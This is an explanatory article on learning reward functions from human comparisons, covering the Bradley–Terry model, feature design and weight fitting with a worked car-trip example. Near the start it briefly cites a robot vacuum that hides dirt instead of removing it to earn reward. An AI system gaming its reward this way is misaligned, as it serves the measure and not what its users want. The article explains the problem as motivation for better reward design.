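# Reward functions learned from preferences: how they are parameterised and how to interpret them

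## Learning a reward from comparisons

Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what a person wants from comparisons. The person looks at two stretches of behaviour, such as two drives by the same car or two clips of a simulated robot, and says which is better. An algorithm uses many such answers to estimate a reward function, which assigns higher numbers to behaviour the person likes more. Engineers can then train a machine to earn as much of that reward as possible, and researchers can study the function as a description of the person's preferences.

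The methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Usually a programmer writes the reward function by hand. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes problems with this approach. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt instead of removing it. When a task has conflicting aims, the programmer has to put numbers on a trade-off that nobody has stated.

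### Terms, and an example

Reinforcement learning treats behaviour as a sequence of steps. At step $t$ the agent, the system that acts, is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy for a whole episode produces a trajectory, the sequence $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. A segment is a part of a trajectory, often a clip of a second or two.

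A feature is a measured quantity on which the reward depends, such as speed or distance to the next car. A per-step reward $r(s,a)$ scores one state and action, and the return is the sum of these scores along a trajectory or segment. In the simplest case the reward is linear: it multiplies each feature by a number, the feature's weight, and adds up the products. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, which presents a software library for this kind of learning, write the return of a linear reward as

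$$R(\tau) = \sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} w^\top \phi(s,a) = w^\top \Phi(\tau),$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ lists the features at one step, $w$ lists the weights and $\Phi(\tau)$ is the total of each feature over the whole trajectory. With a linear reward, then, the totals are all one needs to know about a trajectory in order to score it.

Suppose a passenger cares about two features of a car trip, its length in minutes and the number of times the car brakes hard. The passenger's true weights are −0.2 per minute and −0.8 per hard brake.

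| Trip | Minutes | Hard brakes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | −0.2 × 20 = −4.0 |
| B | 14 | 2 | −0.2 × 14 − 0.8 × 2 = −4.4 |

If one step is one minute, a smooth minute scores −0.2 and a minute with one hard brake scores −1.0. Trip B has twelve smooth minutes and two with one hard brake each, so its total is again −4.4. Trip A is slightly better for this passenger. Trip B is six minutes shorter, but each of its two hard brakes is as bad as four extra minutes.

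### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

We can't observe the passenger's weights directly. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older of the two approaches that this subject combines, tries to infer them from what a person does. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed the problem as finding the unknown reward for which given behaviour is optimal. They also identified its main difficulty, which they called degeneracy, that a great many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that one of them is the reward that equals zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. A driver who always chooses trip A over trip B shows only that they consider a hard brake worse than three extra minutes, and it could be as bad to them as four extra minutes or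 forty.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to match an expert's performance despite this problem. Their main example was highway driving, where a driver balances following distance, speed and lane choice, among other things, and they doubted that they could specify the right weights by hand. They assumed that the reward is linear in known features and worked with feature expectations, the average feature totals that a policy produces (with later steps counting somewhat less). Their algorithm keeps a list of policies. At each round, it finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy on the list by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin falls below a small tolerance. Some mixture of the listed policies then has nearly the same feature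 expectations as the expert, and so earns nearly the same reward under any linear weights of bounded size, including the true ones. This guarantee covers only performance. The weights the algorithm finds need not resemble the expert's, which doesn't matter if the goal is a car that drives well but matters a lot if the goal is to learn what the driver values.

People also make mistakes. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) treated the problem as preference elicitation, the task in decision theory of working out which outcomes a person prefers and by how much. They still used demonstrations as data but changed the statistical model, assuming that the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\eta\, Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally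 afterwards. When $\eta$ is large, the demonstrator almost always picks the best action, and when it is near zero, the choice is close to random. From this assumption and a prior, they computed a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single reward function. In randomly generated decision problems and mazes, policies based on the inferred rewards scored higher than the demonstrator on the demonstrator's own reward function.

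### From demonstrations to comparisons

People can say which of two trajectories is better more easily than they can demonstrate a task or score a trajectory. A demonstration requires somebody who can perform the task, and *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues) gives controlling a robot arm with many joints and performing an aggressive driving manoeuvre as examples where this is hard. The paper adds that people also find it hard to say how much numerical reward a trajectory deserves.

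*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) considers swarm robotics, where the goal concerns the swarm as a whole. An expert can neither write a reward for a single robot nor show it what to do, but can still judge the result. The agent therefore demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks the demonstration against the best one so far, and the agent updates its model of the expert and picks another policy to try. The model is linear, and its features are the share of time a trajectory spends in each of several typical combinations of sensor and motor readings. A clustering algorithm finds these combinations without any knowledge of the task. The method then chooses weights that put the preferred trajectory ahead by a fixed margin wherever possible, with a penalty for each shortfall. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two test problems, a car that must build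 up momentum to climb a hill and a simulated cancer treatment.

A comparison between two trajectories yields at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues note, whereas a demonstration is a sequence of informative choices. But good demonstrations are scarce in robotics, and learning from comparisons alone is slow, so *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) combines the two. The *APReL* library also does this, using any available demonstrations to form a rough initial estimate of the weights and then comparisons to refine it.

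Wirth and colleagues observe that a demonstration can be read as an implicit comparison, in which the expert prefers the demonstrated trajectory to all others, so much of the mathematics carries over. Inverse reinforcement learning can improve on the expert, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had already shown by allowing for the demonstrator's errors, although Wirth and colleagues argue that it cannot because it never receives feedback on new trajectories. Comparisons do, however, let a person judge behaviour that no human has produced.

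People can compare single actions, single states or whole trajectories. Wirth and colleagues regard trajectories as the least demanding for the person, who can judge them by their outcomes. Trajectories make learning harder for the algorithm, which must work out which steps were responsible for the preference, a task known as the temporal credit assignment problem.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons one needs an assumption that connects scores to answers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, and it has long served to rank players in sports. The probability that one option beats another is the logistic function of the difference in their scores. For two trajectories,

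$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(A) - R(B)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". For the two car trips, the difference is −4.0 − (−4.4) = 0.4, and with $\beta = 1$ the passenger prefers A with probability $\sigma(0.4) \approx 0.60$. If asked about many pairs of trips that differ by this much, the passenger would choose the worse trip about four times in ten.

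The number $\beta$ sets how noisy the answers are, with a lower $\beta$ making them more random. It has the same role as $\eta$ in the model of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis and is called the inverse temperature for historical reasons. The passenger chooses A with probability 0.88 at $\beta = 5$, 0.52 at $\beta = 0.25$, and 0.5 at $\beta = 0$. Because $\beta$ only multiplies the reward, comparisons cannot distinguish a consistent person with mild preferences from an erratic one with strong preferences, so most authors set $\beta$ to 1 and let the size of the weights account for it. Researchers set $\beta$ explicitly when they simulate the judge. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) reports on a benchmark of this sort in which two leading algorithms performed well with an error-free judge and much worse as the judge's answers became more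 random.

Fitting the model means choosing the reward function that makes the observed answers most probable. For $N$ comparisons, with $\tau_i^+$ the preferred trajectory and $\tau_i^-$ the other, and with $\beta = 1$, the quantity to minimise is the negative log-likelihood

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(R(\tau_i^+) - R(\tau_i^-)\big).$$

The true weights give a loss of −log 0.60, or about 0.51, if the passenger prefers trip A, and about 0.91 if the passenger prefers B. Weights of −0.2 and −0.4 would reverse these losses, because they make B the better trip by the same 0.4. One answer does little to distinguish the two sets of weights, but a few hundred answers about varied trips will distinguish them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as "logistic regression on reward differences". Statisticians have fitted models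 of that type for decades.

The formula depends only on differences in score, so adding the same constant to every trajectory's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The model also puts all options on one scale. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, each with probability at least one half, the model requires the probability of preferring A to C to be at least as high as the larger of those two. It therefore cannot represent circular preferences, which might arise if the person judged one pair of trips by comfort, another by speed and another by scenery. Fang and colleagues describe the restriction in terms of free parameters. Ten trips form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but a Bradley–Terry model has only nine free parameters, and the passenger's linear reward has two.

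### Clips and neural networks

Earlier reward functions were mostly linear, and the tasks were small. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear function with a neural network that scores a single observation and action. The network's scores are summed over a clip of one or two seconds, and this sum replaces $R$ in the Bradley–Terry formula. People compare pairs of clips. They may also call two clips equal, which counts as half a vote for each, or decline to compare them, which removes the pair from the data. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the current reward estimate, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

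Under the plain formula, the chance of a wrong answer approaches zero as the difference in score grows, but a tired or distracted person can misjudge even an easy pair. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" therefore assumes that one answer in ten is a coin toss, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human answers per task performed close to agents trained with the true reward. On seven Atari games, agents trained with 5,500 human answers per game learned a good deal on most of the games but never got past the first level of Qbert. The experimenters also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which it is hard to write a reward, in under an hour. The results with human judges come from single runs, and the experimenters judged the backflips themselves,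 so the exact figures are less reliable than the general finding.

In one of their side experiments, the network learned much less from comparisons of single frames than from the same number of comparisons of clips. In another, all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, and the learned reward captured only part of the task. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so volleys went on indefinitely.

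The basic method is still in use. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) trains a simulated robot arm with a reward function fitted to comparisons using a Bradley–Terry model, although a vision-language model (a system that interprets images and text together) now judges the comparisons.

### Three choices

The Bradley–Terry formula needs a score for each trajectory but does not specify how to compute it. The model's designer decides this by choosing the features, the level at which the reward applies and the form of the function.

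The reward can depend only on its features. If the passenger also hates sharp turns and nobody recorded them, no pair of weights on minutes and hard brakes will describe that dislike correctly.

A per-step reward scores each moment separately and adds up the scores, while a trajectory-level reward scores the whole trajectory at once and need not be a sum. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis mention an agent that collects gold coins in a maze full of traps. Its utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out, and zero if it does not. A coin's value therefore depends on how many others the agent has and on whether it escapes, so a fixed score per coin cannot represent this utility.

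The reward function may be a weighted sum of features, a neural network or something in between. A weighted sum is easy to read, and people still choose it for that reason. For example, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) represents each agent's priorities as linear weights on separate values, and tests this on route choice in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. A neural network can fit preferences that no weighted sum of the given features can, but none of its parameters corresponds to anything like the penalty for a hard brake.

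## Choosing the features

The passenger's reward has two features, minutes and hard brakes, because someone chose to measure them. Designers can write the features themselves, let an algorithm learn some of them from people's answers, or have a language model write them as code. Written features are easier to interpret, but learned ones can capture things the designer overlooked, so several methods combine the two.

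### Features written by hand

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, use four hand-written features to describe how a simulated car drives. These measure how close the car is to the centre of a lane, how close its speed is to a target, whether it points down the road, and how near it is to another car. Each feature is a short formula, so anyone who can read it knows what its weight rewards. The heading feature, for example, is the sine of the car's angle, which is 1 when the car points straight ahead, 0 when it is sideways and −1 when it faces backward.

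But writing each formula also involves judgements. The collision feature depends on squared distances, so it penalises another car just behind as much as one just in front. No weight on this feature can describe a driver who minds one more than the other. Sadigh and colleagues had earlier used similar features and learned nearly the same reward for all their participants. Katz and colleagues suspected that the features were too coarse to show how the drivers differed.

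Good features are hard to pick even for small tasks. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) tried hand-picked features on three standard control problems, learning from demonstrations instead of comparisons. In one, an agent must balance a pole on a moving cart and can score at most 500. The hand-picked features scored 93, although the researchers had refined them by trial and error. An automatic method scored 455. It starts from every state variable, every square and every product of two variables, which gives 14 candidates for this task's four variables. It then keeps the candidates whose totals over a trajectory best predict how typical it is of the demonstrations. Using all the candidates scored only 115, possibly because irrelevant features had picked up chance correlations.

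One could also skip features and train a neural network on raw measurements. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, object that the network must then learn at the same time which aspects of a situation matter and how much each one matters. In their example, a person shows a robot arm how to carry a cup around a laptop. The robot could equally well conclude that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths. Ruling out such interpretations takes a lot of varied data.

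### Adding a learned feature

Katz and colleagues keep their four written features and add a fifth that a neural network computes:

$$r(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_4\phi_4(s) + w_5\,\phi_{\text{net}}(s).$$

The network takes the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car, and outputs a number between −1 and 1. Training fits the network and the weights jointly to the person's answers.

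Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of simulated drives, which an algorithm chose based on their earlier answers. They then compared 75 more pairs, which were the same for everyone. The researchers trained on 70 of the first 100 answers, used the other 30 to select the best of 40 training runs, and tested on the final 75. The learned feature improved prediction accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-written features already predicted best. The network has about 600 parameters and could easily overfit 70 answers, but the gains appeared on pairs outside the training data. Learning more than one extra feature helped little, because the new features were redundant.

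Katz and colleagues interpreted the new feature by holding some of its inputs fixed and varying the others. For one driver, its value peaked when the car pointed straight down the road and dropped quickly to its minimum on either side. The written sine feature falls off gradually and penalises a backward-facing car more than a sideways one. When they mapped the new feature's value for different positions of the other car, it was low close to that car and off the road. It was highest just to the left of the other car, which they interpreted as a driver's wish to maintain speed and keep up with traffic.

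The map was also symmetric between front and back because the network received only the distance between the cars, which doesn't distinguish ahead from behind. This symmetry could be misread as indifference on the driver's part. When the researchers added an input that indicates whether the gap along the road is growing or shrinking, the symmetry disappeared, and this driver turned out to prefer being in front.

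A learned feature also changes how one should interpret the weights on the other features. For some drivers, the learned feature favoured turning right, and the hand-written heading feature had a large enough weight to cancel this. That weight alone would exaggerate how much these drivers care about going straight, so one has to interpret the two features together.

However, the learned feature made the rewards more personal. The best trajectories for nearly all the drivers were almost identical when the rewards used only the written features, but they varied once the learned feature was added. These varied trajectories all stayed on the road and avoided collisions, except the one for the driver whose predictions had not improved.

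### Asking people about features

A comparison shows which option a person prefers but not why. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, therefore follow each comparison with a question about which feature was most responsible for the choice. They assume that the person names feature $f$ with probability

$$P(f) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,|w_f\,\Delta_f|\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big(\beta\,|w_i\,\Delta_i|\big)},$$

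where $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two trajectories in their totals of feature $f$. The person is most likely to name the feature that makes the largest contribution to the difference in return, in either direction.

Suppose the passenger compares trip A, which takes 20 minutes and has no hard brakes, with trip C, which is worse in both respects, taking 22 minutes and having two hard brakes. With weights of −0.2 per minute and −0.8 per hard brake, trip A is ahead by 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.0, and the passenger prefers it with probability 0.88. For another passenger, with weights of −0.8 per minute and −0.2 per hard brake, trip A is also ahead by 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.0, so the comparison cannot distinguish the two passengers. The follow-up question helps to distinguish them because, with $\beta = 1$, the passenger who minds braking more names the hard brakes with probability 0.77, while the one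 who minds delay more names them with probability 0.23.

Basu and colleagues tested the idea on seven driving features. In simulations with 20 different sets of true weights, the extra question led to more accurate weights for the same number of queries. Ten students then answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with the extra question, and an algorithm learned one reward from each set of answers. In ten new situations, the students preferred the drive from the reward learned with the extra question 74% of the time.

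Adding a feature question may also make people's comparisons more consistent. In a pilot study, the estimated $\beta$ was 5.65 with a feature question and 1.6 without one. However, the algorithm had picked pairs that differed in only a few features for the queries with a feature question, and such pairs may be easier to judge. Letting people answer "I don't know" also helped in simulation. Surprisingly, most of the benefit of feature questions disappeared when the algorithm tried to anticipate these answers while choosing what to ask.

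The person can choose only from features that the reward already contains, and has to understand what each one means. A passenger who hates sharp turns can't report this if the list includes only minutes and hard brakes.

Bobu and colleagues let people teach the missing feature. The person guides a robot arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to a comfortable distance away. They call this path a feature trace, and each state on it should have a higher feature value than every later state. A trace of 31 states, the average length in one of their experiments, therefore supplies 465 ordered pairs. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula, with feature values in place of returns. A second term in the loss pushes all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low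 one. The person teaches each feature separately before the algorithm learns how to combine them.

Their method can also detect that a feature is missing. When a person pushes the robot's arm to correct it during a task, the algorithm compares the push with the most efficient push that would change the known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably trying to correct something the known features don't capture, and the robot requests traces for a new feature.

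An expert taught a real robot arm six features this way. Height above the table and distance from a laptop needed only four traces each, while a feature about passing over or between two objects needed more and was still imprecise. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, and their errors were much closer to the expert's than to those of an untrained network. Bobu and colleagues had trouble training on positions and orientations together because the two were correlated in the raw data. They therefore gave each network only one kind of input, which requires knowing in advance which kind the feature depends on. They combined the features into rewards using demonstrations and corrections, but the taught features would also work with comparisons.

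### Features whose importance depends on context

A robot can pass freely over a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one. A linear reward on distance from the stove cannot express this, because its weight is the same in both cases. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that the person's priorities have not changed between the two situations, only the relevance of the feature. They therefore leave the weights alone and adjust the features. Each base feature $\phi_i$ gets a calibrated version that also depends on the rest of the state, and the reward is a weighted sum of these:

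$$r(s) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i'\big(\phi_i(s),\, s\big).$$

If the passenger minded hard braking only while holding a hot drink, the calibrated feature would equal 1 for a hard brake with the drink and 0 for one without it. The weight would stay at −0.8.

People teach these features by comparing two states and choosing the one where the robot better respects a feature, such as distance from the stove. They can also answer that the two are equal. For example, giving this answer when the stove is off in both states teaches the network to ignore the distance when the stove is off.

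In three simulated tasks with a robot arm, rewards built on calibrated features needed about a tenth as many preference answers as rewards built on representations a network had learned from several tasks together. After 5 to 10 answers, the rewards built on calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate. These counts exclude the 100 to 300 queries each method used beforehand to learn its features. The simulated users' preferences also followed a weighted sum of calibrated features, exactly as the calibrated-feature method assumes, which gives it an advantage it might not have with real people.

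Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also had 12 people teach a robot how context should affect its distance from a person and from a stove. The participants rated the calibrated features as closer to their own preferences than the original ones, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 answers. Six participants agreed on how a utensil's sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, but the other six described five different patterns, so a single calibrated feature shared by everyone would have misrepresented many of them.

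The method had some trouble in the simulated tasks, where a learned feature could still vary with distance when the stove was off. It also needs an existing list of readable base features to improve.

### From objectives to features

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives a procedure for drawing up the list of features. The designer writes down every objective of the task and asks why each one matters, repeating the question until the answers are ends in themselves. For example, avoiding traffic and construction saves time, avoiding tolls and taking fuel-efficient routes saves money, and driving safely and smoothly reduces collisions and discomfort.

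The designer then chooses a measure for each of these fundamental objectives, such as trip duration in seconds, cost in dollars or peak acceleration. If a machine could improve one measure without serving its objective, Shi and Knox recommend using several measures together, so that the easiest way to satisfy them all is to do what the person wants.

The resulting list is usually too long, and many of its entries depend on one another. To shorten it, the designer draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The designer also gives each variable a measurement cost and marks the ones that the reward must account for. A variable counts as covered if the reward includes it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The designer then chooses which variables to include so that all the marked ones are covered at the lowest total cost.

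The following graph for the passenger's trip, with invented costs, shows how this works.

| Variable | Direct causes | Cost | Must be covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | none | 5 | no |
| Following distance | none | 3 | no |
| Minutes | traffic density | 1 | yes |
| Hard brakes | traffic density, following distance | 2 | no |
| Fuel used | hard brakes | 3 | yes |
| Comfort rating | hard brakes | 6 | yes |

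Measuring the three marked variables directly costs 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. Measuring traffic density and following distance covers everything else and costs 8. But measuring minutes and hard brakes is enough and costs only 3, because hard brakes are the only direct cause of both fuel use and comfort in this graph.

Shi and Knox prove that a set of variables is a valid cover exactly when it includes at least one variable on every path from a root cause to a marked variable. One such path runs from traffic density to minutes, and the lowest cost of any variable on it is 1. Another runs from following distance through hard brakes to comfort, where the lowest cost is 2. The two paths share no variables, so every valid cover has a total cost of at least 3.

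For larger graphs, Shi and Knox turn the task into a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve efficiently. Each variable becomes a pipe whose capacity is its cost, and the arrows become connections of unlimited capacity. The lowest-cost cover is the set of pipes with the least total capacity that, if closed, would stop all flow from the root causes to the marked variables. When some costs or causal links are unknown, the designer can start from the marked variables and replace high-cost ones with lower-cost causes, though this does not always find the best solution.

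An error in the graph can lead to the wrong choice of features. If sharp turns also affect comfort and cost 4 to measure, minutes and hard brakes no longer cover the comfort rating, and the cheapest cover becomes minutes, hard brakes and sharp turns, at a cost of 7. A designer who forgot about sharp turns would get the two-feature answer with no warning, and a car trained on it might swerve where it would otherwise have braked. Even when features cover a variable, a weighted sum of them may not be able to replace it. For example, hard brakes might fully determine comfort, but if comfort drops sharply after the third one, a fixed penalty per brake can't describe this. Shi and Knox support their framework with proofs but no experiments. They obtain the weights from a person's answers to hypothetical comparisons.

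### Features written by language models

Language models can write an entire reward function as code from a description of the task. However, according to *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), the average reward function produced this way fails, and finding a good one takes several runs.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) introduces Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), which uses language models only to write the features, and learns the weights from comparisons. EARS needs no trajectories from the real task or a simulator, which is useful where trials are slow, expensive or dangerous.

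In the first stage, two copies of Gemini 3, a language model from Google, hold a structured conversation, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. Starting from a short description of the task and a list of what the system can observe, they collect objectives that people might have, discard those that can't be measured from the observations, and write a small Python function for each of the rest. For setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, the features might include the share of the population in a critical condition and the severity of the current rules. The models also estimate the likely range of each feature's total over a whole trajectory.

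In the second stage, the algorithm creates trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature from its range. For a car trip, it might draw 14 minutes and two hard brakes, and the trip would not have to be driven. This works because the reward is linear, so weights that fit the totals also apply to single steps. The algorithm generates many pairs and selects the one whose answer is most uncertain given the answers so far as its next question. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. Many of these trajectories could never happen, but a preference between them still provides information about the weights.

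Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin doses for a diabetes patient and a fleet of self-driving cars on a highway. Each domain had two true reward functions, taken from an earlier benchmark. To score a learned reward, they ranked 500 trajectories by the learned reward and by the true reward, then computed Kendall's tau. This is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and 0.84 means they agree on 92% of pairs.

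In the main comparison with direct prompting, both methods started from the same written description of what the reward should achieve. For direct prompting, a language model turned the description into a complete reward function. For EARS, Gemini used the description to judge pairs of imagined trajectories. The table gives the average of three runs with a very detailed description. A language model had written this description after seeing the code of the true reward, and in most cases the description included the exact trade-offs.

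| True reward | Direct prompting | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with a penalty for tightening rules when infections are low | near 0 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without that penalty | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, mainly health risks | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, mainly cost of treatment | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed with safe gaps and smooth driving | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, average speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

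EARS beat direct prompting by the most where direct prompting did badly, above all on the health risks of insulin. When the true reward was just the average speed, there was nothing to trade off, and the language model could write the reward from the description. The detailed descriptions contain more than most people could provide, so the researchers repeated the test with more realistic ones that list aims, things to avoid and rough priorities. The result for the health risks of insulin was similar, 0.27 for direct prompting and 0.85 for EARS.

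With the realistic description, EARS did worse than direct prompting on the traffic reward that combines speed, gaps and smoothness, scoring about 0 against 0.27. The goal in that description is "a sweet spot" between fast traffic, smooth driving and safe gaps, but it does not specify how much each should count, so Gemini judged pairs without being given the trade-offs. The detailed description includes them, yet EARS still scored only 0.20, so the features may also have been part of the problem. The true reward drops to zero after any collision, whatever else happens, and a weighted sum of separate features cannot easily reproduce that.

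In another test, the researchers replaced Gemini as the judge with a substitute for the true reward. The true reward applies to real steps and cannot score an imagined trajectory, so they fitted a function of EARS's own features to the true ranking of the 500 test trajectories. With 2,000 noisy answers from this judge, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin rewards. These scores are probably too favourable, because the researchers fitted the judge to the same data they used to score the result.

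The written features made a large difference. When the researchers skipped the first stage and used the raw observations as features, the insulin scores fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. The raw observations include many variables unrelated to any objective, and the algorithm wasted questions on pairs that differed in those variables.

All the answers in these experiments came from simulated judges or Gemini. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can make sensible choices between imagined trajectories, some of which are physically impossible. The experiments also do not show whether two language models in conversation would think of everything that real patients or drivers care about, because the true rewards came from a benchmark.

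## Fitting the weights of a linear reward

Once the designer of a linear reward has chosen the features, only the weights are left to find. The simplest way to find them is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over the weights and use it to choose the next question. If people never made mistakes, the weights could be found by geometry alone, because each answer would rule out all the weights on one side of a hyperplane.

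### Logistic regression on feature differences

With a linear per-step reward, a trajectory's return is $w^\top\Phi(\tau)$, so the difference between two returns depends only on the differences in feature totals:

$$R(A) - R(B) = w^\top\Phi(A) - w^\top\Phi(B) = w^\top x, \qquad x = \Phi(A) - \Phi(B).$$

Trip A is six minutes longer than trip B and has two fewer hard brakes, so $x = (6, -2)$, and the passenger's weights give a difference of 0.4, as before.

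Under the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$, the person prefers the first trajectory of pair $i$ with probability $p_i = \sigma(w^\top x_i)$. Let $y_i$ be 1 if they chose the first trajectory and 0 if they chose the second. The loss is then

$$L(w) = -\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

This is logistic regression with feature differences as inputs and no constant term. A constant term would represent a habit of choosing whichever option comes first, regardless of its features.

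The derivative of each term with respect to $w^\top x_i$ is $p_i - y_i$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

Each answer contributes to the gradient of the loss in proportion to the model's error in predicting it. At the minimum these contributions sum to zero, so $\sum_i p_i x_i = \sum_i y_i x_i$.

Differentiating again gives the matrix of second derivatives, $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top$. Along any direction $v$ in the space of weights, the curvature of the loss is

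$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(v^\top x_i)^2,$$

which is never negative. The loss is therefore convex, so it has no local minimum that is worse than the global one, and any standard optimiser will approach the lowest possible loss. Neural network rewards don't have this guarantee.

The curvature is zero only if $v^\top x_i = 0$ for every pair. If the matrix whose rows are the differences $x_i$ has full column rank, no nonzero $v$ satisfies this, and at most one set of weights minimises the loss. Suppose that in every pair the faster trip saves exactly three minutes for each additional hard brake. Weights of −0.2 and −0.8 then predict the same answers as weights of 0 and −0.2, or even +0.1 and +0.1, which describe a passenger who enjoys both delays and hard braking. Collecting more answers about pairs with this trade-off would not distinguish between these weights, but adding one pair with a different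 trade-off would.

Clips of equal length cause a similar problem. If people compare only ten-minute clips of driving, the difference in minutes is always zero, so their answers contain no information about the weight on time.

The loss must also have a minimum. If everyone always prefers the trip with fewer hard brakes, a larger penalty on hard braking always fits the answers slightly better, so its weight grows without limit. In practice, people prevent this by limiting the size of the weights or penalising large ones.

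### The passenger's weights

Suppose 100 people compare two trips that are identical except that one is five minutes shorter, and 73 choose the shorter trip. They then compare two trips of equal length, one of which has one hard brake fewer, and 69 choose the smoother trip. Each question varies only one feature, so the best fit reproduces both shares exactly. Inverting the logistic function gives the log-odds:

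$$\log\frac{73}{27} = 0.99 \approx 5 \times 0.2, \qquad \log\frac{69}{31} = 0.80.$$

The weights are therefore about −0.2 per minute and −0.8 per hard brake.

When several features vary at once, this shortcut doesn't work, and an algorithm has to follow the gradient. With both weights at zero, the model predicts a 50–50 split on each question. The gradient is then (50 − 73) × (−5) = 115 for minutes and (50 − 69) × (−1) = 19 for hard brakes. Newton's method divides each gradient by its curvature, which is 625 for minutes and 25 for hard brakes, and moves each weight by the result in the direction opposite to its gradient.

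| | Per minute | Per hard brake |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After one step | −0.184 | −0.760 |
| After two steps | −0.199 | −0.800 |

If the penalties are additive, these weights again predict a 60–40 split in favour of trip A, even though nobody compared trips A and B.

The fit treats 100 people as one person who answers each question 100 times. If 73 of them always chose the shorter trip and the other 27 always chose the longer one, the data would look the same as if each person had a 73% chance of choosing the shorter trip, but the fitted weight would describe none of them. Telling these cases apart requires several answers from each person.

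### A distribution over weights

Logistic regression returns one set of weights, although many others may explain a handful of answers nearly as well. The Bayesian alternative starts with a prior distribution $p(w)$ and multiplies it by the probability of each answer:

$$p(w \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; p(w)\prod_i P(\text{answer}_i \mid w).$$

The discussion of feature questions described two passengers, one with weights of −0.2 per minute and −0.8 per hard brake, the other with −0.8 and −0.2. If each set of weights starts with a probability of 50% and the passenger chooses trip A over trip B, the probability of the first set rises to 98%, because a passenger with the second set, who minds delay more, would choose trip A only about 1% of the time. If the passenger chooses trip B, the probability of the first set falls to 29%. A wrong answer can therefore mislead the algorithm, but later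 answers can correct it.

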